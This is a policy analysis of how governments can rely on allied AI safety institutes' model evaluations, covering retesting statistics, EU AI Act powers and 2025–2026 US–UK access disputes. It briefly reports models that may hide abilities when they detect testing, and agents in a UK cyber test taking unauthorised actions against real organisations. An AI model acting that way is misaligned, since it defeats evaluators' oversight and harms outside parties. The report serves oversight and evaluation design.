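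ISED proposes that every evaluator disclose its relationship with the developer. For a government institute, this disclosure should cover the government's contracts with the developer and the names of any officials outside the institute who can change or hold back a report. It would also help if the testers signed the version that goes to allies. The Network has not required any of this.

Finally, a partner might test well but withhold its worst findings, perhaps for a good reason, such as giving the developer time to fix a weakness. The public record is a poor guide to what an institute has found. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had tested 22 models it did not name. When UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024, outsiders could not tell whether it did so to protect a sensitive method or because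 the results were alarming.

UK AISI usually approves a test plan before it gets access to a model, a practice that NAAIMES recommends and calls preregistration. If an institute sent its ally the approved list of tests before starting, the ally could later match each test to a result or to a note that the result was being withheld. The note would reveal little, but the ally would know which tests to run itself. No published agreement requires institutes to exchange these plans.

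### What a second test adds

Even an honest and capable partner can miss a danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do. A second test gives the governments another chance to find what the first one missed.

How much it helps depends on whether the two testers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a particular danger with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one tester's miss says nothing about the other's. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same things. The chance that both miss is

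*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance of two unrelated misses. The second is the covariance, which adds the misses that have a common cause. The table uses *p* = 0.2.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both testers miss the danger | Share of the first tester's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published an estimate of *p* or *r* for any pair of institutes. But they show that a government loses much more by dropping an independent test than by dropping a near copy of its partner's test.

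Shared tasks and tools raise *r*. An error in one task, such as the wrong filename in the Network's third exercise, misleads every institute that uses it. A shared agent design, or a faulty version from the developer such as the early o1, can keep the model from showing its full ability in both tests. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published one set of results from a single selection of tests, so both governments could have missed an ability outside that selection.

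A model's behaviour can also cause both testers to miss something. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of testing. If a model detects both institutes' tests and hides an ability in each, a second team adds little protection, however independent it is.

There is still a good case for sharing software, because a well-tested tool prevents many mistakes. But suppose sharing tools cuts each of two institutes' chance of a miss from 20% to 15% and raises *r*, the correlation between their misses, from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance that both miss the danger then rises from 7.2% to 8.6%, even though each institute has become better at testing. So it makes sense for institutes to share basic software, which mostly affects reliability, and to keep some tasks, agents and staff separate.

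### How many tasks to repeat

Partial retesting is the best way to address most of these doubts, because it gives the government evidence about the specific result, so it doesn't have to rely on a general judgement about the partner.

The sample size depends mainly on whether the two institutes use the same tasks. Suppose they use separate tasks of the same kind, and the model solves about 35% in each test. The largest gap that chance could easily explain, at the usual 95% level, is about

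1.96 × √(2*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

where *s* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks on each side. With 40 tasks each, this comes to about 21 percentage points. If CAISI reported 14 successes out of 40 and UK AISI got only eight, the 15-point gap would not show that either had made a mistake. To narrow the margin to 10 points, each institute would need about 175 tasks. UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office had only 119 between them for the cyber part of the third exercise.

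The institutes need far fewer tasks if both run the same ones, because neither can then draw a harder set, which leaves only the luck of individual attempts. In the formula, 2*s*(1 − *s*) is the share of tasks on which two unrelated results would disagree, about 45% here. If two runs of the same tasks disagree by chance on only 10% of them, 38 tasks give the same 10-point margin as 175 tasks drawn separately.

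The disagreement could well be greater than 10%. In the third exercise, about half of the easier hacking tasks gave mixed results from one attempt to the next. If half of a partner's tasks are like coin tosses and the rest always give the same result, single attempts by each side will disagree on 25% of the tasks, and the institute will need about 96 tasks. If each side makes five attempts per task, the institute will need only about 20. It makes about 100 attempts either way, but its partner has to hand over far fewer secret tasks.

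When a model rarely succeeds at a task, an ally that repeats a partner's test may see no successes even if the partner made no mistake. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, an ally that ran the test five times would have had a 59% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^5). The ally would do better to compare how far the model got, which was step 17 on average.

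The cost of 100 attempts varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. In another, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's set-up. At the expensive end, the AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of leading models now use hundreds of millions of tokens. The institute's free tool optstop stops repeating a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public tests, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

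### A procedure for partial retesting

Suppose again that CAISI has finished its cyber tests of a new model and UK AISI gets access two weeks before launch. Before reading CAISI's report, UK AISI should write down which findings would make it run its own full test. Otherwise, staff hoping to save two weeks may talk themselves into accepting a doubtful result. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which results would change the next step.

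UK AISI then asks for the test record, the access list and the plan that CAISI approved beforehand. Its staff can't read every transcript, so they read those from about 20 tasks chosen at random. If one task in ten has a fault, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty task (1 − 0.9^20). They also read some transcripts that look odd. *Seven simple steps* suggests checking runs that ended at a limit or in an error, and successes that came suspiciously quickly. Failures probably deserve the most time, since any missed danger would be among them.

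Next, UK AISI reruns the 20 random tasks five times each with CAISI's code and settings. It should choose the tasks itself and leave the odd-looking ones out of the comparison, because hand-picked tasks would distort the score. The repeat run can show that CAISI misreported a result, that its software behaved differently in London, or that the developer supplied a different version of the model. But it will reproduce any mistake in CAISI's code, so UK AISI still needs to read the transcripts.

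A small private test can catch some errors that the repeat run can't. UK AISI uses tasks that CAISI has never seen and an agent that its own staff built, so the two institutes should be less likely to make the same errors. The test can be short, because one clear success at something CAISI reported as beyond the model would show that CAISI's result is too low, although a few failures would prove very little.

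The results then decide what happens next. The table gives some reasonable triggers, which the two institutes could adjust for each area of testing.

| What UK AISI finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scores on the repeated tasks differ by more than chance would explain | Looks for the cause with CAISI, and runs the full test if they can't find it within two days |
| The model succeeds in the private test at something CAISI thought it couldn't do | Runs its own full test of that skill |
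| CAISI planned a test but gives neither a result nor a reason | Treats that area as untested |
| CAISI had a more restricted version of the model | Repeats the tests that the restriction could have affected |
| None of these | Accepts the rest of CAISI's result and records that it has done so |

Accepted results also need an expiry date. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed changes that could justify testing a released model again, such as a major update, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) or new access to tools such as web search. It also listed developments outside the company, including better agent software and new ways to get around safeguards. Under an agreement, a result could expire when any of these happens, and after a few months regardless, because gradual improvements in users' methods may go unnoticed.

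A partner's finding that a model can't do a dangerous task should expire sooner than a finding that it can, because better tools might later help the same model succeed but won't make it less capable. Findings about safeguards are an exception, because the developer may have since fixed a weakness that testers found.

The whole procedure might fit into a week, but it works best for automated tests, which are already the quickest to run. A government would save much more by not repeating an uplift study, but repeating a fifth of one wouldn't give a clear answer. It could ask for the participants' work and mark a sample again, which would check the grading but not how the partner ran the study. Checking a sample also can't reveal a test that the partner never mentioned, so the government still depends on the test plan and the partner's honesty for that.

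### When a partner has to stop testing

A trustworthy partner may also become unavailable. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

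The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute announced that most evaluation could resume that week. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest cyber test, so at least some demanding tests were running again by then.

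The interruption lasted about nine weeks, long enough for two consecutive 30-day access periods of the kind the American executive order allows. An ally that had left its cyber testing to Britain could have gone that whole time without new results on the most dangerous abilities, even though Britain had not acted in bad faith.

UK AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR. The audit examined the agents' conduct, not their scores, but an ally that had relied on one of those evaluations would still have wanted to know whether anything in it had changed. An agreement on reliance should therefore require a partner to report any pause in testing and any serious fault it later finds in a test.

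A second partner might not have been able to fill the gap. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident. An accident at one institute can therefore affect other testers' access to the same company's models. Two partners may not only miss the same danger but also become unavailable at the same time.

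An ally that had regularly retested samples of British work would have had some of the code and staff who knew how to run it, so it could have begun testing soon after a developer gave it access. But one that had given up cyber testing altogether would have had to hire people first.

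## Deciding what a government must still test itself

A government should keep doing some testing, partly because it may otherwise have to hire testers in a hurry. Other reasons are often grouped together as "sovereignty". They are easier to judge separately, because some require a national test and others require only a national decision.

### The sovereignty objection, claim by claim

A government answers to its own public. If a model that CAISI had tested helped someone attack a British hospital, voters would blame British ministers, and they could not vote out the American officials responsible for the test. But a government can be accountable for a decision without producing all the evidence behind it. Pesticide regulators in the OECD scheme use foreign laboratory data and still answer to their own publics. To be accountable, ministers do have to explain why they trusted a result, which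 is hard if their officials have seen only a headline score.

A country's law may also cover risks that its partner never tested for. American testing concentrates on national security. The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. An American report could be excellent on weapons and cyberattacks but contain nothing on manipulation. Even if the EU fully trusted CAISI, it would still need its own tests for whatever CAISI had left out.

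Countries also differ in their infrastructure, languages and enemies, but these differences matter more for some tests than for others. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and web servers, so a model that can break into one in Washington can probably break into the same one in Nairobi. But a country would probably have to build its own test on a copy of its electricity controls, since no other government is likely to do so. Language matters most for tests of safeguards and agents, as the Network's exercises showed. Enemies matter mainly when officials interpret a score, since a government facing a skilled criminal group may worry about a level of ability that another government would tolerate.

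A partner will also protect its own systems first. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House made its September 2026 request because it wanted US systems secured before developers shared new models with partners. That was reasonable for an American government, but British systems needed protecting too.

Some tests require secret information. The AI Security Institute argues that state testers are uniquely able to use national security information in their evaluations. A country with nuclear weapons can check whether a model's advice on designing one is correct, but it is unlikely to give the answers to an ally that has none. So the country that holds the secret has to run the test itself. For other countries, secrecy is a reason to rely on a partner. Canada and Japan could not write a good test of this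 kind, so they can either use a partner's brief summary or go without any results.

Finally, an institute that stops testing may lose the skill to judge other people's tests. This is probably the strongest of these claims. In the Network's exercises, tracing a low maths score to faulty software, or noticing that a task gave the wrong filename, required people who understood the tests. But an institute can keep this skill without testing every new model in every area, by practising on open models, repeating samples of its partner's tests and running full tests in a few areas. It is unclear how fast the skill fades, but models and tools change so quickly that even a year without testing could matter.

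### Accepting a measurement and keeping the decision

A government can address much of the objection by accepting a partner's measurement but deciding for itself how much danger to tolerate. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain and the EU could align their methods for measuring risk, so that they could recognise each other's measurements, while setting their own thresholds to suit domestic priorities.

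Suppose CAISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Britain might have decided to press for stronger safeguards at a success rate of 10%, and Canada at 50%. They would act differently on the same measurement, and neither would have to run the attack again.

The reply is weaker when the measurement already contains a judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no one compels them to disclose these as decisions. Government testers make similar choices. If CAISI stopped after ten attempts because that was enough for its purposes, its result would be little use to a country worried about a success rate of 2%, because a model with that rate would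 fail all ten attempts about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

Safeguard results depend more on this judgement than capability results do. In their 2024 summary of the Sonnet tests, US AISI and UK AISI noted that what counts as a harmful request is "often subjective" and that developers' approaches to acceptable use differ between jurisdictions, "including between the United States and the United Kingdom". National law doesn't affect whether a model finds a hidden flag in a capability test, but it can affect whether a response counts as harmful. An explanation of how to buy a handgun may help with an ordinary purchase in Texas or a serious crime in Britain.

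A small change in the list of requests can therefore change the result a lot. Suppose a partner tries 200 harmful requests and the model answers ten, or 5%. A second government adds 40 requests about things that are legal in the partner's country but not in its own, and the model answers 36. The rate on the longer list is 46 out of 240, or 19%, although the model and its safeguards are the same.

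A partner's jailbreaks are easier to reuse than the success rate it reports for them. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, every government would call that a failure. A second government could try the partner's jailbreaks on a list of requests that fits its own law, which would save it the work of inventing new attacks.

### What EU law lets the AI Office demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The office therefore does not have to depend on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena lists the office's main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

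Under the current text of the Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the information it has formally requested is insufficient. It can also investigate "systemic risks at Union level" from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from a scientific panel that advises the Commission. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

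*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging where this is necessary to keep the test confidential. UK AISI asks for deep access too, but it has to accept what the developer offers.

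The Commission can also act on what it finds. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if the developer appears to have broken the Act. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act when it took effect on 27 July 2026, but these testing powers appear unchanged. The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus amended, and Article 92 has no such marks.

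Another amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing products built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A foreign test of the model alone might not show how a chatbot built on it behaves, because a product can add tools, instructions and filters.

The AI Office has only begun to use its powers. Its first reported step was to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office considered insufficient, and that the requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects. If the answers were also insufficient, the office would have grounds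 for a test. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

Despite being a large market, the EU did not get early access to one of the most powerful models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Brussels had to negotiate for it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The delay is weak evidence about Article 92, because ENISA is separate from the AI Office and the delay began before the Commission could enforce the rules.

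### Whether the AI Office can use someone else's test

The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 68 of the Act requires them to have expertise in AI and to be independent of any AI provider. The Commission can find them through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

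These rules do not mention foreign governments, so it is unclear whether UK AISI could serve as an expert. It has the skill, but the Commission would have to consider UK AISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Even if UK AISI were appointed, its work would be a new European test with British staff, and the developer would have to provide access again.

Using a finished British or American result would be simpler. Article 92 does not stop the AI Office from reading one before it decides whether to test. The Office could ask for any findings the foreign institute had shared with the developer, though classified parts might be missing. The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but UK AISI is not a regulator, so lawyers would have to work out whether it qualifies.

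A thorough foreign report could remove one of the grounds for a European test. If the developer's documents, including that report, were enough to judge compliance with the Act, the AI Office could not justify an evaluation by saying that it lacked information. It could still evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk.

Basing a fine on a foreign result would be harder. Before fining a developer, the European Commission has to give it the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions. Exceptions include one for internal documents of "other competent authorities", but the Commission does not specify whether this covers a foreign institute. CAISI would probably hesitate to hand over sensitive transcripts on those terms.

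The AI Office could therefore use a foreign result to decide what to examine, then run its own test of anything it might have to defend in court. This would save much more effort on models that looked harmless than on those that looked dangerous. The reverse is closer to true for a government without enforcement powers, which can act on a partner's worrying result immediately but has more reason to check a reassuring one.

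### Whether a government test counts under the EU code

Developers that sign the EU code agree to let qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that can reach its own conclusions. UK AISI and CAISI both seem to meet this definition. The code neither names government institutes as evaluators nor excludes them.

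Another clause makes this less certain. It requires developers to describe how input from outsiders, "including governments", affects their release decisions, "other than as the result of independent external evaluations", according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the same part of the code. A lawyer could argue that this wording puts governments and evaluators in separate groups. The more natural reading is that governments can influence developers through evaluations or in other ways, and the clause covers only the other ways. On that reading, a British test could count.

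The test would still have to meet the code's standards, under which evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The American executive order allows up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, so a test that used all of them would barely be long enough. A two-week test at UK AISI would last only ten business days. UK AISI could reply that it designs much of its testing before it gets access, and the code counts design as part of the time evaluators need.

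If a British test did count, the developer could rely on it instead of arranging another outside evaluation of the same risk. The AI Office would keep its power to test the model again.

### Governments that cannot demand a test

Britain and the United States still have only voluntary access to developers' models, so a British decision to run a test itself has little effect unless the developer cooperates. UK AISI may do better to identify a few tests that it would strongly resist giving up than to insist on a full set for every model.

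The EU has nearly the opposite problem. Its AI Office has strong legal powers, but these are of limited use without enough people to run the tests. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They cited UK AISI as an example of how to recruit, although it has no regulation to enforce.

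Without a partner's result, smaller members of the Network may have no pre-release test at all. For the Network's multilingual exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five outside bodies, including a university institute and a small security company, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It used the same five for the exercise on agents.

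Among these members, Singapore and Japan helped to lead both exercises, while Canada and Kenya took part. But even the leaders showed only that they could test the models available to them, and taking part gave nobody a right to test unreleased American models. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the exercise on agents aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

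A partner's result is worth much more to a country that has no other test results. If a tester misses a particular danger 20% of the time but passes on everything it finds, its result raises such a country's chance of learning about the danger from zero to 80%. For a country that already has that result, a second, equally good test with unrelated errors raises the chance from 80% to 96%, a fifth of the first gain. Kenya could therefore sensibly accept a British result without the checks that UK AISI should make before accepting one from CAISI.

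Smaller institutes can also offer something in return. Kenya is better placed than Britain to judge whether a model's answers in Swahili are harmful, and it can test this after release without special access. If Kenya regularly shared those findings with UK AISI, UK AISI would have a practical reason to share its own results with Kenya before the next launch.

### Sorting the tests

The table suggests how a government with a capable institute and a trusted partner might divide its tests.

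| Test area | What to do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry questions from public sources | Use the partner's result | The science is the same everywhere, and the partner can share the questions |
| Software and AI development | Use the partner's result | The tasks do not depend on the country |
| Uplift studies | Use the partner's result after reading how it ran the study | They are slow and costly, and repeating a small part would settle little |
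| General hacking ability | Repeat a sample and add some private tasks | A missed danger could be serious, and scores depend heavily on the agent and the effort |
| Loss of human control | Repeat in part with a different test design | A model may behave differently if it detects a test |
| Safeguards | Reuse the partner's attacks on a national list of requests | Countries disagree about what a model should refuse |
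| Local languages and law | Keep national | Graders need to know both |
| Manipulation of voters or consumers | Keep national | Persuasion depends on local politics and culture |
| Attacks on national infrastructure | Keep national | A realistic test needs details that would help an attacker |
| Weapons questions based on classified knowledge | Keep national if the government has the knowledge | It cannot safely share the questions or answers |

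Even for the tests it leaves to its partner, the government should read some transcripts when a model looks surprisingly weak. It should also keep someone on staff who has recently run that kind of test, or it will soon be unable to tell whether the transcripts look right.

A smaller institute would also use the partner's results for most tests in the middle group, and spend its time on local languages and law. The AI Office would run more of the tests itself, because it may need its own evidence on hacking or safeguards if it expects to order a developer to change a model. It could still skip a test where a foreign result gave it no reason to act.

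A government can usually leave its own language tests until after the model's public release. Many manipulation tests can also wait, though a government might want the manipulation tests sooner if an election is close. It should test for classified weapons knowledge and for help with attacks on national infrastructure before release, because a developer can't recall instructions that a user has already copied.

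Britain would therefore still need early access to American models even if it accepted most of CAISI's results. It would run fewer tests, so it could ask for less of the developer's time. But its tests on weapons and infrastructure would require a version with the safeguards switched off, which a developer is likely to guard most closely.

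## Preparing for a partner that limits access: Britain and the United States, 2025–2026

Developers do not always decide for themselves whether to hand over such a version. In September 2026, the White House asked to test new models before Britain did. By the time the press reported the request, Anthropic had already launched a model that UK AISI had not seen. Any government that depends on American models or American results could face the same situation and can prepare for it.

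### Testing after the 2024 reports

Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the new names as part of a wider shift from safety towards security, and says the American institute's mandate now centres on national security. The shift could make results harder to share, since governments usually show security findings to fewer people than they do safety research.

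The two institutes kept working with the same developers. The safeguard testing that Anthropic described in September 2025 appears to have been parallel testing, because both institutes took part and neither is known to have skipped a test.

OpenAI described a clearer split that month. CAISI worked on the security of OpenAI's AI agents, while UK AISI had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The British work was continuous and not tied to a particular launch. The institutes may not have agreed on this division of labour. OpenAI may have asked each one for help with what it did best, and its account does not show that CAISI gave up a biology test because Britain was running one.

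The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the most likely case of one institute relying on the other's tests instead of running its own, because the two published a single set of results. If both used a score from a test that only one of them ran, that was reliance on a small scale, but they did not publish which institute ran each test. Kimi K3 also came from a Chinese company, so the assessment provides little evidence of how the two governments would share access to an American model.

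In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. CAISI may have tested both models too, but it published little of its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British tests duplicated American ones.

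### How Washington came to test first

American officials had been preparing for a larger role since the spring. In May 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed leading developers on the planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called that month's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized fast innovation. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of the agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

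President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Ten days later the administration went much further with two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It barred all non-US nationals from using them, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to the models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. The ban would presumably have covered British government testers too.

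Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August, the administration completed the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that officials were already discussing the next steps. Gizmodo reported that the order required the framework to be classified, so allies may never be able to read it in full.

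The published order gives the US government 30 days of access before a model is released to "other trusted partners". It is unclear whether UK AISI counts as one. If it does, a developer that follows the order closely will give the US government access before UK AISI, even without a special request from the White House. The framework covers only cyber tests, so in principle British biologists could start work on a model while the Americans were still testing its hacking skills. The September request, however, covered whole models.

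### What happened in September and October

Some of the events of 2026 are much better documented than others, as the last column of the table shows.

| Date | Event | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 July | UK AISI tests seven models, among them Mythos 5 | UK AISI's own account |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI has already tested | A Cabinet Office spokesperson |
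| 8–9 September | The press reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch | People familiar with the matter, speaking to the Financial Times |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports a British confirmation of Politico's story | An unnamed British official |
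| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed the request | The newspaper's report, on which the US government and the companies did not immediately comment |

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Stan reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access. So British testers almost certainly did not get the model before launch.

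The report of the request relies on unnamed officials, but they came from both governments, which makes it fairly strong. According to Stan's summary of Politico's report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had briefed the companies in May. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

There is less public evidence for the reversal. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story, which included no confirmation from the companies or the US government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the same story, adds that Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google had also withheld models.

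Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico wrote that it "asked" them to. The difference matters legally because a company may refuse a request. But Anthropic had lost all its foreign users to a government directive three months earlier, so it would have known what refusing might lead to.

It is also uncertain whether the request caused the Mythos 5.1 decision. Butcher presents it as the cause, and a senior US official told Politico that testing first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision, and OpenAI gave UK AISI a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week. OpenAI's action could still fit the US policy if US agencies had finished testing the model in time for Britain to test it before launch.

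Another possible explanation is UK AISI's July incident, after which Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 attempts. eWeek attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. The incident would give Anthropic its own reason to be careful with the next version. It doesn't explain why the company tied wider access to talks with the US government, so American policy probably played some part.

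### The two governments' reasons

The senior US official gave Politico two reasons, with different consequences for allies. One was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners. The other was that "they're American companies".

The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, so a government would want its own defenders to have a head start. Britain's July incident could have strengthened that case, but no American official cites it in the press accounts.

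But giving a model to a government laboratory is very different from releasing it. British testers also don't seem to be the weakest point in the models' security. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving may be inclined to defend the institute, but if he is right, withholding models from British testers protects them only slightly.

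The argument also weakened once a model was public. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. It treats these as the models affected by the request that Politico reported two days later. By then UK AISI's staff could presumably have used the public versions like any other customer, so withholding the models could only have kept staff from unreleased versions, such as those with the safeguards off.

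A more practical difficulty for allies is that the two descriptions of the request imply different end dates. Testing a model takes days or weeks, so a wait "until the US has tested it" would end fairly soon. Securing American systems could take months, because someone has to find each flaw, fix it and persuade thousands of organisations to install the fix. A wait justified by nationality would have no end date.

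British ministers said little in public that could offend the White House or the companies. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. A spokesperson added that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In private, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. An institute that depends on voluntary access has good reason to complain quietly, and doing so worked if the Telegraph is right.

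These accounts include no public explanation for the American reversal. Reuters interpreted it as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Without a stated reason, Britain can't know what would lead to a renewed request.

### What Britain missed

UK AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days. The model launched 23 days before Politico's report, and the Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's. The accounts of the reversal mention unreleased models but do not make clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

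UK AISI could still learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says that they have the same weights, and that Fable 5.1 went on general release the same day with stronger safeguards. From 1 September, British testers could therefore have tried to get round those safeguards and checked Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. They could also have examined part of the model's hacking ability, because Fable 5.1 lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

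Anthropic also reported that the new models matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 in July, so it could treat its own results as a rough minimum for Mythos 5.1. It would then have to trust Anthropic's comparison of the two versions, but that requires much less trust than relying on Anthropic for the whole evaluation.

The institute could not measure the model's full ability before launch or report a weakness in time for Anthropic to fix it. Its own pause in high-risk cyber testing, which lasted until about 1 October, would have limited that measurement even if Anthropic had sent the model. The access problem and the pause overlapped for a month, so Washington can't be blamed for every missing cyber result.

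Britain lost a test and may have received no American results in its place. None of the press accounts mentions Britain receiving any during these weeks or using any in a decision. That omission is weak evidence, because the two governments could have exchanged results secretly through intelligence channels. Anthropic's summary of its external testing credits METR and does not mention CAISI or UK AISI.

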